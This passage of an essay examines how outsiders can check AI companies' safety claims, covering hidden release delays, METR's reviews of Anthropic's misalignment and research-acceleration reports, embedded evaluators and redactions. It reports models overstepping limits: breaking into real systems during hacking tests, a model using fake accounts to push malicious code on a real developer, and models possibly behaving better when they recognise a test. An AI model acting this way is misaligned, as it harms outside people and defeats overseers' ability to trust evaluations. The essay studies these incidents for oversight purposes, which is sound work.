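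Events in 2026 give the argument some support. After their incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic paused similar kinds of training, built monitors that stop suspicious activity, and turned to the same outside evaluator, METR. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety while both prepared to go public. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

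But both companies had just had the same kind of incident, so they might have taken the same steps independently. Better evidence of influence would be a company that copied a costly practice from a rival without having had an incident of its own. OpenAI and Google could provide it by delaying their own next pretraining runs, but neither has announced a delay.

Competition can also make companies less willing to delay releases. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, giving competition as its main reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing other companies into both. If the industry's best practice is still far from adequate, as he believes, this is a bad trade-off. He also worries that job applicants may praise a practice mainly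 to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts talent.

A METR report strengthens this objection. It estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Even if the six-week delay stopped all progress, which it does not, Anthropic would achieve in the other 46 weeks of the year what would have taken 92 weeks at the old speed. Development would still be about 77% faster than the year before.

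Good practices can spread through the industry even as companies have less time to use them. A red team that had six months to study each new model might soon have three, and a six-week pause would not make up the difference. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions to slow down. Amodei agrees at least in part, since he is asking for laws that would bind his rivals as well as Anthropic.

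### Delays that nobody hears about

Companies have more reason to announce a delay that makes them look careful than a release that went ahead over a tester's objection. Some delays also stay hidden because they are embarrassing. OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra only after a newspaper reported it, one day before its annual developer conference. The public learned about Amazon's hiring tool more than a year after the team disbanded.

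OpenAI has deactivated the second model in the Hugging Face breach, according to Fortune (2026), but has never published its name. If the breach had not become public, probably nobody outside the company would know the model existed. Smaller holds leave even less trace, such as when an engineer removes a feature after a bad test and the product ships on time without it.

Overruled objections usually become public only when something else goes wrong. OpenAI described its testers' doubts about GPT-4o after users had complained about the update. If the testers had been overruled about a fault users couldn't see, such as slightly lower scores for women's CVs, the company would have had no complaints to answer.

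Missing cases can distort the record in either direction. In this invented comparison, two companies each find 100 serious faults before a release:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the release | 30 | 80 |
| Delays that become public | 15 | 15 |
| Releases the product anyway | 70 | 20 |
| Such releases that become public | 5 | 5 |

A newspaper reader would see 15 delays and five careless releases at each company, and might conclude that both delay a release for three out of four faults. In fact, Company A does so for 30% of faults and Company B for 80%. More news stories of the same kind would not help the reader tell the companies apart. That would require counting all 100 faults at each company, including those that led to no delay, and only someone with access to the company's internal records can do this.

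## How an outsider can check that the work was done and mattered

Customers, investors, regulators and journalists rarely see a company's internal records and usually get only a few pages that the company wrote about itself. Such an account can mislead even if every sentence is true, because a company that writes "we tested it" hasn't said whether the test was any good or whether anyone acted on the results. The reader should therefore ask four questions separately.

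| Question | Evidence that counts | Evidence that counts for little |
|---|---|---|
| Was the work done? | A plan dated before the tests; the testers' access and hours | A policy that requires testing; the name of an audit firm |
| Was it done well? | Failed tests, margins of error, a list of what nobody tested | A long report; a perfect score |
| Could it have changed the decision? | Thresholds set before the results; a product that the company changed or held back | A remark that the findings "informed our approach" |
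| Did it reduce harm? | Fewer incidents after release, counted in the same way as before | An absence of complaints |

### Plans, failures and dates

A dated plan takes almost no time or money to produce, and a company can't easily invent one afterwards if somebody outside holds a copy. The recruitment firm could send its week-3 thresholds to its first customers. When the results arrive, a customer can compare them with the plan and ask about any planned test that is missing.

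Failed tests are often more informative than passed ones. In the earlier example, the tests raised an alarm for 13% of 10,000 products. A company that ran similar tests on 20 products would have about a 6% chance of seeing no alarms (0.87<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.062). If it reports 20 clean results, its products may be unusually good, but weak tests or unreported failures are more likely.

A reader can find some mistakes only with the underlying data. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR found that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

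Dates help show whether a test could have changed the decision. METR published that review in May 2026, about three months after Anthropic released the model. It could improve the next risk report, but it came too late to affect the release.

Companies also point to what their safety measures cost them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers a critic with a list of such measures, including strict biological safeguards and the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that they were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. A large cost is fair evidence that a company will sometimes give up money for safety, but much weaker evidence that the measure worked.

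### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from the models it had by 15 July. One part covers misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with three kinds of argument: the models probably can't do much serious harm in secret, they probably don't have severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and if they do, monitoring and other safeguards have a reasonable chance of stopping the harm.

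METR's assessment came out on 20 October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither. Its comments on the draft led to minor changes, none of which altered the conclusions.

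The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They attributed it mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or to training meant to align the models. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

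Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement, because developers are constantly making models more capable. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that a model could do catastrophic harm in secret, a 20% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.5%. If the next model is 80% likely to have the ability and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 8%. So a low rating that depends mostly on what the current model can't do shouldn't be carried over to a later one.

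Anthropic had acknowledged part of this in advance. It lists as limitations that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that recognises a test can behave better during it than it otherwise would.

The review helps answer the first two questions about Anthropic. Anthropic did assess the risk, and outsiders who had a fuller version of its report found the assessment too weak to rule out what it most needed to. The review could hardly have affected decisions about the models it covers, since it appeared 97 days after the cut-off date. It also did not measure whether Anthropic's safeguards had prevented any harm.

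Two more METR reviews ended in a similar way:

| Review | What METR saw | METR on the risk | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | The report and some private material | Very low | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Low, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| Automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive company data | Low | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

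"Outside experts agree that the risk is low" would be an accurate headline for all three, but it would leave out most of what METR learned. In May, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers of any outside review should check why the reviewer reached its verdict and whether the company supplied that reason.

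### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI developer admit a team of embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. Gyges (2026) quotes the commitment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The evaluators are to verify that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.

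Anthropic began with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face and others. It has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, a looser promise than employee-like access.

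*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the new terms METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still remove non-public information, but METR may then disclose the removal and whether the missing material was important to the findings.

OpenAI has let METR examine its work on particular questions. Before the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist about the conditions of METR's tests, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers raised confidence that the results were not misleading. Early in 2026, OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a pilot examining the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, as described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also investigated the Hugging Face breach. Each of these arrangements had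 a set subject, whereas an embedded team could investigate problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

### What the access has uncovered

Preparing material for outsiders can itself expose faults in an organisation's own checks. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' hacking tests and reported three incidents in which a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff found records the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

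Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed. The search found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The staff who designed the search also already knew what those four incidents looked like.

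Access also lets evaluators compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but it suggested that the speed-up was well below a threshold that, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic may already have passed.

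Readers without special access can compare what a company tells different audiences. Mowshowitz relays a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the matter better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models themselves, one of which is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A legislator who had read only the letter might have concluded that better network settings would solve the problem.

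### What the evaluators may not publish

Giving evaluators more access can leave the public with less evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. This is plausible, and publishing it might even worsen the race between developers. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the material secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much that interest influenced each redaction.

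METR published its main conclusions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly how much of the argument is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement about that part. METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so letting others examine it would have been particularly useful.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. She thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival developers could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could join the argument, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly. Cotra took part in METR's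 investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and she thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret it about as well as she can. That can't be true of the November assessment, however careful METR was, because most of the best evidence was removed.

### Guests rather than inspectors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges, writing a month before METR's team moved into Anthropic, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors away. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.

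Gyges's most serious objection is that METR and Anthropic are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and was one of the four people who wrote the company's first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed.

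None of this proves that METR has softened a finding. It has criticised Anthropic bluntly, including in October, when Anthropic still held a veto. Free use of a model is also hard to avoid for an organisation that has to test it. But an evaluator that hopes to keep its access has a reason to accept the company's conclusion and confine its criticism to the evidence. Outsiders can't tell from the published reviews whether METR did this or was right each time, because the reviews would look much the same either way.

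Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and bar them from holding equity in the company. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would also help with the problem of evaluators' closeness to the companies they assess, since a second evaluator with different personal ties and funders could run the same tests and compare the results. A company could make its evaluators harder to remove by signing a contract for a fixed period of several years and promising to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early. From 2028, the Illinois law will at least require large developers to have an outside auditor.

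An outsider can assess an evaluator by checking who chose it, what it receives from the company, who can end its access, and who can cut material from its report. An evaluator that doesn't disclose these facts gives readers little reason to rely on its verdict.

### Do these practices reduce harm?

Very few studies try to measure whether this work reduces harm to people. *Actionable Auditing* comes closest for AI products, but it measured mistakes on photographs rather than effects on people. The studies that link internal audit functions to better fraud prevention come from other industries. No study seems to compare the harm caused by similar AI products with and without an internal audit, a fairness test, a red team or a release gate.

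A study of whether red teaming reduces serious incidents would be difficult. Suppose 4% of AI products cause a serious incident in their first year and red teaming cuts this to 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,140 products with red teaming and 1,140 without, preferably assigned at random. No company has that many products, and few would let a researcher decide which ones to release without red teaming.

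Incident counts can also mislead. A company that searches 481 million records will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, even if its models behave better. Counts are therefore comparable only between companies or years with similar monitoring and usage.

Tests on models can also have effects outside the test. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

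Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, and so could greater awareness of being tested. Better training would reduce harm after release, but greater test awareness might not. Repeating the same test would not separate the two explanations, because a model that recognises the test will pass it every time. Separating them would require tests that the model can't tell from ordinary work, or records of its behaviour in real use.

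The lack of studies does not prove that the practices fail. When a team repairs a security fault before launch, it is reasonable to believe that the repair prevented some harm, even if nobody can measure it. But a company that claims its programme has made people safer is usually reasoning from individual repairs like this, and it should describe them.

### The recruitment firm's public statement

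Suppose the recruitment firm launches its assistant in week 26 and three months later puts six sentences on its website.

| Sentence | Value as evidence |
|---|---|
| "We are committed to fair hiring." | None; the firm could publish this without running a single test |
| "An independent audit approved our assistant before launch." | Little; the auditor is an employee, and the sentence omits her standards and findings |
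| "In our first test, it recommended women 73% as often as men." | Good evidence that the firm ran a test and will admit a failure |
| "We corrected how it treats career breaks, and the figure rose to 95% on 800 new CVs." | Good evidence that the test changed the product, but without the margin of error |
| "Expert red teamers spent 280 hours attacking it." | Some evidence of effort, though the contracted experts worked only 200 of those hours |
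| "We have received no complaints of discrimination." | Almost none; rejected applicants rarely learn why the assistant turned them down |

The two sentences with unflattering or checkable numbers provide nearly all the evidence. A customer should ask for the confidence interval around the 95% figure, which is wide because only 200 of the 800 applicants were women. The sentence about red teaming leaves out what the testers found. If they found four serious faults and the engineers repaired three, the customer needs to know about the one that remains.

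The firm could fix the weakest sentence by writing that its own auditor, who reports to an executive outside the product team, checked the assistant against limits set in week 3. That sounds less impressive than "independent audit", but the customer could ask to see the dated limits.

None of the six sentences shows that the assistant has reduced harm, because the firm never mentions what happened before customers had it. An assistant that leads recruiters to interview women 95% as often as equally qualified men is an improvement if the customer's earlier figure was 85%, but makes things slightly worse if it was 99%. Only the customer can make this comparison, because it has the old hiring records and the firm does not. The customer should ask for a contract that gives it the results of the weekly run of 200 test CVs and notice of every change to the supplier's model. It should also compare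 its own interview rates for women and men after the first hiring season.
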